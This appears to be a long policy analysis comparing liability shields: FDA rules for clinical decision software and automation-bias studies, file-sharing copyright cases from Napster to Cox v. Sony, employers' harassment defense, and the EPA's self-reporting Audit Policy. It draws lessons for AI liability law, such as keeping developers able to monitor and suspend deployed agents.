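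The exact figures may not carry over to practice because the AI product was simulated. Real software should also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would leave doctors fewer errors to catch but might also make them less watchful, as reliable driver assistance seems to do to drivers.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below what the professionals achieved without AI advice.

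### Whether explanations help

Vendors are supposed to make review possible by explaining their software's recommendations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of explanation on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases that included scans, and was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

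| GPT-4 output | Change in accuracy compared with no help | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. For the list, the last column shows how often radiologists adopted a wrong first choice.

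The FDA assumed the opposite in 2022, when it considered a list safer than a single answer. Perhaps a list looks so thorough that doctors stop searching for alternatives. But the comparison depends on very few errors. GPT-4's accuracy figures imply that its first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the list format, five in the single-diagnosis format and four in the reasoning format. The errors were not always in the same cases, and some may have been easier to spot than others.

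Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. Their figures support this only weakly, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare answer. Some of the benefit may have come from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. It was not significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though this also removed cases in which GPT-4's help mattered more.

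*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. A vendor could therefore supply every explanation the FDA recommends without making errors easier to catch.

### When doctors keep their own judgment

In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, with or without its reasoning, rejected at least about 70% of the wrong ones, though rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than finding the right one.

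*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, tested whether physicians simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. Physicians who used the chatbot wrote clinical notes that were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who worked without it. This reassuringly suggests that they weren't copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show that they caught its mistakes. They may have ignored it, or its assessments may have matched what they would have written anyway.

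Ignoring good advice also harms patients. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model apparently did not use much of the help the model could have given, so a law encouraging more skepticism might have made their diagnoses worse.

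### Nobody has to show that the check works

A vendor can generally decide for itself that its software meets the four criteria, though it can ask the FDA for a determination. It doesn't have to show that clinicians catch the software's errors. At the March 2026 briefing, the FDA official said the agency had no specific recommendations for usability tests that would demonstrate independent review, but might ask for test results if it doubted a product's status. Weissman points out in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* that "time-critical emergency" and understanding the basis for a recommendation both lack clear definitions and need more testing in real settings.

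The experiments on wrong advice suggest a stricter condition. A regulator could have clinicians use a product on cases with planted errors, and exempt it only if they caught a large enough share while still accepting most of the correct advice. A vendor could not pass just by adding a page of explanation. The test would probably overstate how well clinicians catch errors in practice, because people in a study may be more careful than they are at the end of a night shift, but it would still measure whether supervision works. A regulator could test an AI agent's approval feature the same way, by planting harmful actions among those the agent asks a person to approve.

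## Copyright rules that rewarded online services for having less control

The medical software exemption and the rules for driver assistance both favor products that keep a person at least nominally in charge. American copyright law gave makers of file-sharing software nearly the opposite incentive. Companies risked liability for their users' copying if they could supervise those users, so engineers built networks that made supervision impossible.

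### Liability for what users copy

Someone who shares a song without permission directly infringes its copyright. Copyright owners can sue, but suing millions of people one at a time is slow and expensive. Law professor Tim Wu explained in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003) that copyright owners had long relied instead on suing gatekeepers, the few publishers and distributors that could copy works on a large scale.

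A company that only helps others infringe can also be liable. In *Peer-to-Peer File Sharing and Copyright Law*, the attorney Fred von Lohmann (2003) described the rules at the time. A company was liable for contributory infringement if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. It was liable for vicarious infringement if it had the right and ability to control the infringer and profited directly from the infringement, even if it didn't know what its users were doing.

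Control affected copyright liability long before the internet. Wu notes that a court held a dance hall liable when the orchestra it hired played music without permission, while courts have traditionally not held landlords liable for their tenants' infringement.

In 1984 the Supreme Court limited contributory liability in a case about Sony's video recorders. People could use the recorders to infringe copyright, but they could also legally record a program to watch later. The Court held that merely selling a product capable of substantial lawful uses did not make Sony liable. Sony also had no way to control a recorder once a customer took it home.

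### Why Napster's index exposed it

Napster, a music-sharing program, launched in June 1999 and soon had tens of millions of users. Users kept the songs on their own computers and sent them directly to one another, but Napster's server kept the index of available songs and connected people who wanted to trade.

Record companies sued that December. They had sent Napster notices of thousands of infringing files and then showed that the files were still available, which established that Napster knew about the infringement. The courts also found that Napster had control because it could block users who supplied infringing files, so its lawful uses were no defense to vicarious liability. The ruling led to Napster's bankruptcy.

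The appeals court told Napster to police its system as fully as the system's architecture allowed. A company with more power over its users therefore had a heavier duty to stop them from infringing copyright, and could reduce that duty by giving up the power.

### Moving functions off the company's computers

Programmers soon released networks that left companies with less to control. The table compares these networks with Napster and an earlier MP3.com service, which kept songs on its own servers.

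| System | Where the songs were | Where searches ran | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3.com's service | Company servers | Company servers | Remove any song |
| Napster | Users' computers | Company server | Block users and remove songs from the index |
| Early Gnutella | Users' computers | Users' computers, which passed requests along | Almost nothing, since no company ran the network |
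| KaZaA and Grokster | Users' computers | Users' faster computers, called supernodes | Help users log in, but not stop them from sharing |

Two programmers at an AOL subsidiary wrote Gnutella and released it in March 2000. AOL quashed the project, but volunteers continued it. Wu describes the design as an intentional effort to avoid a lawsuit, but the design made the network worse. Gnutella crashed in July 2000 and was unusable for more than a month. Nobody could make users share files, and one study found that almost 70% of them shared none.

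KaZaA and Grokster used a compromise called FastTrack. Supernodes made searching much faster, and a central server still handled tasks such as registration. But if the companies had switched off all their own computers, users could have continued trading files with little or no interruption.

Later Gnutella programs refused requests from people who shared nothing, to encourage sharing. Wu warned that this might make their developers easier to sue, because it suggested they had some control over the network.

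The software for BitTorrent, which became popular later, transfers files but leaves search to separate websites, so its developer doesn't need to run a search index.

The shift to decentralized networks is better evidence that liability changed a design than anything in the history of driver assistance, because programmers accepted slower and less stable networks to avoid lawsuits. But decentralization also saved companies the cost of large servers and kept the network running if one computer failed.

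### Legal advice to give up control

In his 2003 guide for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, von Lohmann told developers that the Napster ruling had left them two options, "total control or total anarchy." They could build a system that let them monitor users thoroughly and block infringers, or one that made monitoring and blocking impossible.

The guide recommended that developers who chose anarchy leave out remote kill switches, automatic updates, and contract terms that let the company cut a user off. Usage reporting and customer support could both give the company knowledge of infringement. If a user asked why a download of *The Matrix* had failed, a helpful answer might become evidence against the company. Von Lohmann also suggested splitting functions among different companies and releasing the code as open source, since a company can't cut off access to a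 program that anyone can copy.

Some of this advice had other justifications. Von Lohmann had security as well as legal reasons for thinking users should be able to refuse updates. But a company that followed all of this advice would have trouble fixing a dangerous flaw or even learning that one existed.

Total control was legally safer in principle, but a business whose users mostly came for copyrighted songs would have driven them away by blocking those songs. A rule that allows only full supervision or none will push a company toward none if much of its revenue comes from activity that supervision would stop.

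The strategy worked at first. In April 2003 a federal judge ruled for Grokster and for StreamCast, which made a similar program called Morpheus. The judge compared them to sellers of video recorders and copy machines. An appeals court agreed in 2004, partly because the decentralized design kept the companies from knowing about specific infringements and from supervising users.

### The Grokster ruling looks at intent

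The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2005. It held that a company is liable for infringement, under a rule called inducement, if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright.

The evidence of intent was strong. StreamCast had courted Napster's users with the proposed advertising line "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" Grokster had sent users a newsletter promoting its ability to find popular copyrighted music. Both companies sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing. StreamCast had also blocked the internet addresses of organizations it thought were monitoring its network.

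The Court treated the companies' failure to develop filters as further evidence of intent. But it added that a company selling a product with substantial lawful uses would not be liable merely for failing to prevent infringement. It also said that ordinary customer support and product updates would not by themselves create liability, which removed part of the reason for von Lohmann's advice.

The inducement rule made it harder for a company to advertise piracy and then say that its architecture left it unable to stop it. But a company that didn't promote infringement could still distribute the same software. The ruling also left the vicarious liability rule in place, so having control could still expose a company that profited from infringement to liability. In a revised guide, von Lohmann (2006) cautioned developers that the Court had addressed only some of the legal issues they might face.

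### A safe harbor that requires the power to remove

Congress had already given companies that store other people's material a very different incentive. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, protects online services from paying damages for users' infringement. It covers four functions: transmission, temporary caching, hosting, and search. File-sharing software often fit none of them, because Congress had not anticipated it.

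The main conditions for a host are:

- Knowledge: the host does not know that particular material infringes and is not aware of facts that make this apparent. If it finds out, it promptly removes the material.
- Control: the host does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- Takedown: the host promptly removes material after receiving a valid notice from the copyright owner.
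- Repeat infringers: the host has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, and reasonably carries it out.

A host must be able to remove files and close accounts to meet the last two conditions, so a company that followed von Lohmann's advice to give up all control could not qualify. But the control condition seems to penalize the same ability. If being able to delete files counted as control, a host that profited from infringement would lose its protection for having the tools the statute requires.

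A federal appeals court resolved this conflict in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). It held that control under section 512 requires more than the ability to remove or block material. A video site could therefore keep the ability to remove videos without losing the safe harbor.

### What hosts built

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. Most of the services received few notices and had people review them. Some large ones received so many that they processed them automatically, and some did more than the law required by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly.

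YouTube's Content ID, which Section 512 does not require, is the best-known example of such a system. Copyright owners supply copies of their works, and software compares new uploads with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect its advertising revenue, or track its audience.

YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007, the year Viacom sued it. The safe harbor probably made the system possible by letting YouTube grow without paying for every infringing upload, but it can't explain why YouTube did more than it required. Urban and colleagues attribute such measures to lawsuits, threats of new legislation and private agreements with copyright owners. Content ID also lets copyright owners earn money from uploads they would otherwise want removed. Smaller services told the researchers they could not afford similar measures and feared that courts or copyright owners would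 come to expect them.

### Mistaken takedowns

A host that ignores a valid notice can lose its shield, and courts can award up to $150,000 per willfully infringed work. A 1% chance of that award is an expected cost of $1,500, more than most individual uploads earn. Removing lawful material usually costs the host almost nothing. The user can send a counter-notice, but the statute requires the host to wait at least ten business days before restoring the material, and the services in the study said users rarely send one.

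To see how often notices were doubtful, Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of more than 1,800 takedown requests from 108 million that a public archive had collected over six months in 2013. More than two-thirds concerned sites for finding torrents or other files. Law students and researchers examined each request by hand.

| Sample | Requests that raised questions about validity |
|---|---|
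| All requests, nearly all to Google Web Search | 28.4% |
| Google Image Search | 70.2% |
| Google Image Search, without one very active sender | 36.8% |

These percentages include requests that described the work unclearly and requests where the user might have had a fair use defense, which permits some copying without permission, so they are not error rates. About one in 25 requests were fundamentally mistaken, meaning that the target plainly was not the work in question. One request over a song by the singer Usher, for example, targeted the film *House of Usher*. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests had this flaw.

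TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reported that Google acted on 97.5% of takedown requests around the time of the study's release. Google therefore probably honored most of the doubtful ones. Karaganis told the site that people made even more mistakes than software on average, but that automation had increased the number of requests until meaningful human review became difficult or impossible.

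Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* argues that news reports wrongly applied Urban and colleagues' findings to all takedown requests. Google received more than 99% of the notices in the archive, which excluded those sent to YouTube. Google also helped fund the research, though the researchers state that no funder influenced it or reviewed it before publication. They may have undercounted invalid requests, because they generally assumed a request was valid if the targeted material had disappeared, as it had in about a quarter of the main sample.

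Researchers have paid less attention to the opposite error, in which services fail to remove infringing material. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) points out that many researchers in this field are particularly interested in protecting users' expression, and that more data from copyright owners could show how often these failures occur. Without that data, nobody can tell whether section 512 leads hosts to remove too much overall or only to make both kinds of error.

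### Whether the knowledge condition discourages looking

A host that looks for infringement must remove any it finds or lose its protection, so it has less to remove if it never looks. Tesla faced a similar problem in the Benavides case, where its records of a driver's inattention became evidence against it.

The appeals court in the YouTube case gave a partial answer. It held that a host loses protection only if it knows of specific infringing items or of facts that make specific infringements obvious, so general knowledge that piracy is common isn't enough. But a host that deliberately avoids learning about a specific infringement may count as knowing about it. Viacom had also tried to use the advice to developers. Its exhibits included von Lohmann's guide, according to Justia's *Viacom International, Inc. et al v. Youtube, Inc. et al*.

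The ruling makes it less risky for a company to study piracy on its service, since doing so doesn't make it liable for every infringing file. But the company still has little reason to start. Section 512 does not require hosts to monitor their services, and a copyright owner would struggle to prove that a host had deliberately ignored one particular video among millions. A company may look for piracy anyway, as YouTube did with Content ID, but YouTube had commercial reasons to do so.

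### Cox v. Sony removes much of the threat

In March 2026 the Supreme Court reduced the liability that made section 512's safe harbor valuable. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, for continuing to serve customers whose connections had been reported for infringement. Cox received 163,148 infringement notices in about two years, according to the Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026).

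Under Cox's policy, 13 notices could lead to termination. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement during that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The record companies also had evidence that a manager in charge of piracy compliance had told staff to "F the DMCA", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. The policy seems to have been mostly for show, although Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. An earlier ruling had prevented Cox from using the safe harbor for those years, and a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

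The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intends people to use its service for infringement. To prove that intent, a plaintiff must show that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observes that this seemingly rejects the older test, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it were enough.

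Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence." Internet providers had dealt with repeat infringers partly to earn protection from a form of liability that no longer exists. Sotomayor wrote that a provider could now knowingly sell a connection to someone whose previous provider had cut them off for years of piracy. The majority replied that section 512 only creates defenses and does not make anyone liable.

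Sotomayor's argument is strong for internet providers, and Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbor would no longer be useful to them. It is weaker for hosts, because the Court did not consider vicarious liability, under which a company may still be liable if it profits directly from infringement and has the power to stop it. The safe harbor in section 512 therefore remains useful to some services. The decision makes it safer for companies to learn what their users do, but gives them less reason to act on what they learn, and having the power to stop infringement can still contribute to their liability.

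### Rewarding the ability to intervene

An AI law could repeat the file-sharing mistake if it made developers liable mainly for what they know about and can stop. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can log the agent's actions, correct it and shut it down. If those abilities increased the developer's liability, the developer would have a reason to keep fewer logs or to release an open-weight model instead, which it could not recall.

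Aguirre's proposal avoids part of this problem because it applies strict liability to creating a dangerous system as well as operating one. A developer that gave up control after release would still be responsible. But the shield for passive systems does not require the developer to be able to intervene, so a developer could qualify with a model it cannot monitor or withdraw.

A better safe-harbor condition would require developers to keep the ability to suspend a system and to suspend it within a set time after a credible warning. Auditors could check the response times, and such checks would have exposed the gap between Cox's written policy and its 32 terminations. The condition should also penalize needless suspensions, or developers would shut down harmless agents as readily as Google removed search results.

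## The employer's defense in workplace harassment cases

Cox had a written piracy policy but rarely enforced it. American employers can protect themselves from some harassment claims partly by having written policies and complaint procedures. There is probably more research on whether these procedures work than there is for any other defense of this kind.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work, and courts have read it to cover harassment that is severe or frequent enough to create a hostile work environment. The victim sues the employer rather than the harasser, so courts had to decide when a company is liable for a supervisor's harassment.

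### The two-part defense

Beth Ann Faragher worked as a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, in the late 1980s. Two of her three supervisors repeatedly groped her and other female lifeguards. The city had a harassment policy but never distributed it to her division, so her supervisors did not know about it, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court’s Latest Sexual Harassment Rulings*.

In 1998 the Supreme Court decided her case and a similar one, *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. It held that an employer can be liable for a supervisor's harassment even if management neither knew nor could have known about it. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Finds Employers Liable for Sexual Harassment for Supervisors* explains that fault-based liability still applies to harassment by coworkers. The resulting rules are:

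| Who harassed the employee | Employer's liability |
|---|---|
| A supervisor, and it led to a firing, demotion or similar action | Strict, with no defense |
| A supervisor, without any such action | Strict, unless the employer proves the affirmative defense |
| A coworker | Only if the employer was negligent |

To use this defense, the employer must prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee "unreasonably failed" to use the employer's procedures or otherwise avoid harm. FindLaw's *Employers Liable for Supervisors’ Sexual Harrassment Even if No Adverse Action Taken* quotes the Court's wording for both parts. Boca Raton could not use the defense because it had not distributed its policy and so had not taken reasonable care.

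Employers therefore had good reason to adopt policies, training and complaint channels. All three help to show reasonable care. A complaint channel also gives the employer a way to prove the second part of the defense, since an employee's unreasonable failure to use it is normally enough.

The second part creates an odd incentive. If an employee complains promptly, the employer usually can't prove that part, however good its procedures are. A prompt complaint can still help the employer by giving it a chance to stop the harassment before it becomes serious enough to be illegal. But once the harassment is that serious, an employer is safest if it has a respectable procedure that the victim didn't use.

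Roughly three in four people who experienced workplace harassment never even talked to a supervisor, manager or union representative about it. This finding comes from *Report of the Co-Chairs of the EEOC Select Task Force* (Feldblum and Lipnic, 2016), a research review led by two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. Victims feared that nobody would believe them or act, or that they would face blame or retaliation. If a court considers such fears unreasonable, an employer can benefit from its employees' distrust of its complaint procedure.

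### Most employers already had procedures

Most employers had complaint procedures before the 1998 rulings, so the defense can't explain why they adopted them. In 1980, the EEOC had recommended that employers set penalties for harassers and tell employees how to complain. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, report that by the time of the rulings, 95% of companies had grievance procedures for harassment and 74% had training.

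In Dobbin and Kalev's sample of employers, 98% had grievance procedures by 2002, 82% trained managers and 64% trained employees. The Supreme Court's rulings gave employers another reason to offer training, but legal settlements also often required it. By 2016, California, Connecticut and Maine required some employers to provide it.

The Court had therefore mostly attached a legal benefit to procedures that were already common. Its rulings also took effect nationwide at once, so researchers can't compare affected states with unaffected ones, which is how Miller and Tucker studied encryption. The available studies test whether the procedures work, not whether the defense reduced harassment.

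### What happened to women in management

Harassment is hard to measure because training can increase complaints by teaching people to recognize it, and employees in the worst workplaces may deny that it happens. The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev therefore used the share of women in management as an indirect measure. Harassment often causes women to quit, so a program that reduces it should help a company keep women who are or could become managers.

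They surveyed 805 private employers about when each adopted its programs, and combined the answers with annual workforce figures for 1971 to 2002. They then estimated how the share of managers from each group of women changed after a workplace adopted a program, controlling for lasting differences between workplaces, other personnel policies, the local and industry workforce, and trends by state and industry.

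The next table shows the statistically significant changes, except where noted.

| Program | All workplaces | Fewest women managers (under 6.7%) | Most women managers (over 37.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Fewer Asian American women | Fewer Black, Hispanic and Asian American women | More Hispanic women; perhaps fewer white women (not significant at the 5% level) |
| Manager training | More white, Black and Asian American women | More white women | More Black, Hispanic and Asian American women |
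| Employee training | Fewer white women | No gains | Fewer white women |

Manager training had the best results. In workplaces with the fewest women managers, white women's share of management rose by 16% after the training, which would raise a 5% share to 5.8%. In workplaces with the most women managers, the shares of the other three groups each rose by 14% to 16%.

Dobbin and Kalev think the difference between the two kinds of training comes from how they treat attendees. Manager training usually treats them as allies of victims and teaches them to notice harassment and step in. Employee training usually lists forbidden behavior and penalties, which implies that attendees are potential harassers. In laboratory studies, men who scored high on measures of likelihood to harass often scored even higher after this kind of training.

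Grievance procedures may do harm because they expose the people who use them to retaliation. In one survey of federal workers, 66% of women who filed complaints faced retaliation, and formal complaints rarely led employers to move or remove the harasser. Training managers did not improve the results of grievance procedures.

The results for particular groups are less certain than the overall pattern. With three programs, four groups of women and four levels of women in management, the study produced 48 estimates, and one would expect two or three to be significant at the 5% level by chance. But Dobbin and Kalev drew their main predictions from earlier research, and most of the results fit those predictions.

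### What the federal review found about training

Feldblum and Lipnic found only two large evaluations of training that employers had designed and given to their own staff. One covered a utility and an agricultural company. Some employees learned more about what counts as harassment, but their attitudes changed little or not at all. Women did not report experiencing less harassment.

The other evaluation tested a 30-minute program at a university. Participants knew more afterward, and men became more likely to say that sexual behavior at work is wrong. But the men also became more likely to think that both people contribute to such behavior, and they were less likely than other men to consider coercing a subordinate to be harassment.

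Feldblum and Lipnic concluded that the evidence was too weak to show whether training alone prevents harassment. They still called training essential as part of a broader effort, relying mainly on testimony from employers and trainers. In their view, much of the training of the previous 30 years had failed to prevent harassment because it was "too focused on simply avoiding legal liability."

### How a policy becomes proof of compliance

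Courts should be slow to reward an employer for having procedures if those procedures often work badly. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, developed a theory of why courts reward employers for them anyway. Discrimination law is vague about what employers must do, so companies create policies, offices and grievance procedures that signal attention to the law. As these spread, personnel managers and lawyers come to regard them as what the law requires. Lawyers then cite them in court, and judges begin to accept them as evidence that an employer obeyed the law. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organizations the law regulates help determine what it means.

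She called such measures symbolic structures. They can be effective, but they can also leave daily practice unchanged. Compliance theater doesn't require an intent to deceive, because an employer may sincerely believe in a useless procedure.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, a sample of about one in fifty discrimination opinions in a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of structure, from antidiscrimination policies to employee handbooks. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated a structure as evidence against discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Deference became more common over time.

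Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to study who won. Per 100 opinions, judges deferred to about 40 structures, examined and approved 22, and examined and rejected 20. So judges deferred to about half of the structures without seriously examining them, and found nearly half of the rest inadequate. Judges may look more closely when something already seems wrong, but the unexamined structures are unlikely to all be sound.

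Employees won at least a partial victory in 43% of the opinions. They were much less likely to win when judges deferred, even after Krieger and colleagues controlled for the type of claim, the year, the judge's politics and other features of the case. The difference was larger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees more.

This doesn't prove that deference caused the losses. Judges write opinions to justify a result, and a judge who already thinks the employer should win has reason to mention its policies. Krieger and colleagues also could not see cases that settled or that lawyers declined to bring.

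Even a flawed complaint procedure may be enough to support the employer's defense. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Under the company's policy, she was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and the policy included no promise to protect her from retaliation. She and several coworkers had been too afraid to complain. The court acknowledged the policy's flaws but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do."

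Other judges have been more demanding. In 1986, a court ruled for a woman whose company had refused to promote her because of its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that promoting her would not have broken it anyway. In Faragher's case, the Supreme Court also looked beyond the existence of a policy.

Harassment law may even encourage more scrutiny than other discrimination law. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred to employers' procedures less often in hostile environment cases than in cases about whether an employer had intended to discriminate. Intent is hard to observe, which may lead judges to rely on formal procedures. Most of the opinions predate the 1998 defense, so they can't show how judges have applied it. They do show that employers can gain legal protection from their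 procedures even when no statute or ruling provides for it.

### The 2026 change in federal guidance

The employee in *Leopold* pointed out that the company's policy did not meet EEOC guidelines, but the court dismissed the guidelines as nonbinding. Employers now have less federal guidance to follow, because the EEOC voted 2–1 on January 22, 2026 to rescind the harassment guidance it had approved in 2024 (EEOC, 2026). Michigan Public (2026) reports that the agency skipped the usual public comment period.

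The dispute was mainly about gender identity and sexual orientation. Boyle (2026) explains that a federal court had already struck down the sections on those subjects and that the president had directed the commission to act. But the commission withdrew the whole document. The statutes and the Supreme Court's rulings still apply, so the defense has not changed. Employees can no longer cite a current official standard to argue that an employer's procedure is inadequate, although *Leopold* suggests that such standards don't always persuade judges.

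### Reasons for less pessimism

The share of women in management is an indirect measure of harassment. It also depends on hiring, promotion and family leave, and Dobbin and Kalev could not control for every change within a company. For example, a company might adopt a grievance procedure after a scandal that was already causing women to leave. The procedure would then seem to cause a decline that was due to the scandal.

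Companies may also adopt manager training after a scandal, but the number of women managers rose afterward. Dobbin and Kalev considered whether manager training helped only by signaling that the company valued equality. Diversity training for managers should send the same signal, but it did not have the same effect.

An increase in complaints can be a good sign, because it can reflect better reporting rather than more harassment. At the employers in the first training evaluation, complaints to the personnel department rose after the training, but the harassment women reported in surveys did not. The researchers attributed part of the increase to new hotlines and better follow-up. The number of complaints was therefore a misleading measure of the program's effect on harassment.

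Surveys that ask about specific behavior partly avoid this problem. In surveys of federal workers in 1980 and 1987, 42% of women reported at least one of six forms of harassment in the previous two years. In 1994, 44% did. Training was almost unknown in 1980, but three-quarters of the workers had completed it by 1987. Harassment might have increased without the training, but these figures make a large benefit unlikely.

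Having no harassment policy may be worse than having a mediocre one. Feldblum and Lipnic cite a 1998 study in which employees at workplaces without a policy reported the most harassment. Employers without policies may be careless in other ways too, so the lack of a policy may not explain the difference.

### What the better programs had in common

The most promising programs prepare people to intervene. Bystander training, which resembles manager training, teaches people how to respond when they see harassment. A review of studies on college campuses found that it increased students' intention to help and how often they reported helping. Dobbin and Kalev also cite a study of Army trainees, who were more likely to report stepping in against stalking or sexual assault four months after similar training. These studies rely on self-reports, and neither setting is an ordinary workplace.

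Managers also have to take complaints seriously. In a study of the US armed forces, women who thought their leaders made an honest effort to stop harassment found training and complaint procedures more effective and reported less harassment. A company can't get the same result by buying a training course, which makes honest effort hard to write into a legal condition.

There is less evidence on complaint systems. Feldblum and Lipnic recommend several ways to report, so that nobody has to complain to their harasser, along with impartial investigations and protection from retaliation. They also mention systems that hold a report in confidence until someone else accuses the same person, but find too little evidence to endorse them.

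The 1998 defense does not specifically reward these features. An employer can cite either manager training or a lecture on forbidden behavior as evidence of reasonable care, even though the lecture may do harm. A stricter condition would require the employer to show how its procedure worked, including how long investigations took, what happened to harassers, and whether people who complained still worked there a year later.

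Such a condition should not penalize an employer for receiving more complaints, or employers would discourage complaints. AI bills that reward published safety protocols could likewise require records of how a developer handled reported incidents, without treating a low number of reports as proof of safety.

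## Reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations

An employer has little reason to welcome harassment complaints, because it can lose its best defense against liability when an employee complains promptly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried to give companies a reason to report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company can avoid most of the penalty for breaking environmental law if it finds the violation itself, reports it promptly and fixes it.

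EPA adopted its self-policing policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The revised text, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (EPA 2000), explains that the government has too few resources to achieve full compliance unless companies also police themselves. EPA (2021) describes the same basic terms.

### What a company saves by reporting

An EPA penalty has two parts. One recovers the economic benefit of the violation, such as the money a factory saved by installing a filter two years late. The other, the gravity-based penalty, punishes the violator.

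A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays no gravity-based penalty. If it meets every condition except the first, which requires finding the violation through a systematic search, it pays 25% of that penalty. In either case, the EPA can collect the company's economic benefit from the violation, so that it doesn't gain an advantage over competitors that complied on time.

Suppose a violation saved a company $20,000 and would normally carry a gravity-based penalty of $80,000.

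| What happens | Company pays |
|---|---|
| It stays silent and the EPA finds the violation | $100,000 |
| It reports a violation that it found by chance | $40,000 |
| It reports a violation that its own audit found | $20,000 |
| It stays silent and nobody finds the violation | $0 |

If the EPA would find the violation with probability *q*, staying silent costs the company $100,000 × *q* on average. Reporting a violation found in an audit is cheaper only if *q* is above 20%, and reporting one found by chance is cheaper only if *q* is above 40%. A silent company may also avoid the cost of fixing the problem, which raises both thresholds. Even a large discount therefore gives a company little reason to report if it doesn't expect to be inspected.

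The policy also reduces the threat of prosecution. The EPA generally won't recommend criminal charges against a company that meets at least the last eight conditions, acted in good faith and adopts a system to prevent new violations. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and employees remain liable for their own crimes. The leniency doesn't apply if company officials knew about the violation and concealed it.

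### The nine conditions

To qualify for the full reduction, a company must meet all of these conditions:

1. Systematic discovery: it found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance system that shows real diligence.
2. Voluntary discovery: it didn't find the violation through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement already required.
3. Prompt disclosure: it told the EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law sets a shorter deadline.
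4. Independence: it found and reported the violation before the government or an outside complainant was likely to expose it.
5. Correction: it fixed the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
6. Prevention: it agreed to take steps to stop the violation from happening again.
7. No repeats: the same facility had no closely related violation in the past three years, and the violation wasn't part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
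8. No excluded violations: it caused no serious actual harm, created no imminent and substantial danger, and didn't break the terms of an earlier order or settlement.
9. Cooperation: it gave the EPA the information needed to check the other conditions.

The 21 days start when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis to think that a violation may have occurred. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by keeping the news from its executives. If a company isn't sure whether it broke the law, the EPA advises reporting anyway and letting the agency decide.

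The second condition covers only how the company discovered the violation. If no law required the test that found it, the company can still qualify, even if it was legally required to report the violation once it knew. This lets the EPA reward companies for looking for violations without excusing them from existing reporting duties.

The Audit Policy is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than most of the other shields, because it requires companies to correct their violations. A hospital could claim the encryption exemption without protecting its keys, and an employer could cite a complaint procedure that its staff were afraid to use. A company that uses the Audit Policy must report a specific violation and certify that it has fixed it. The EPA also publishes the compliance agreements, so neighbors and competitors can see what the company promised.

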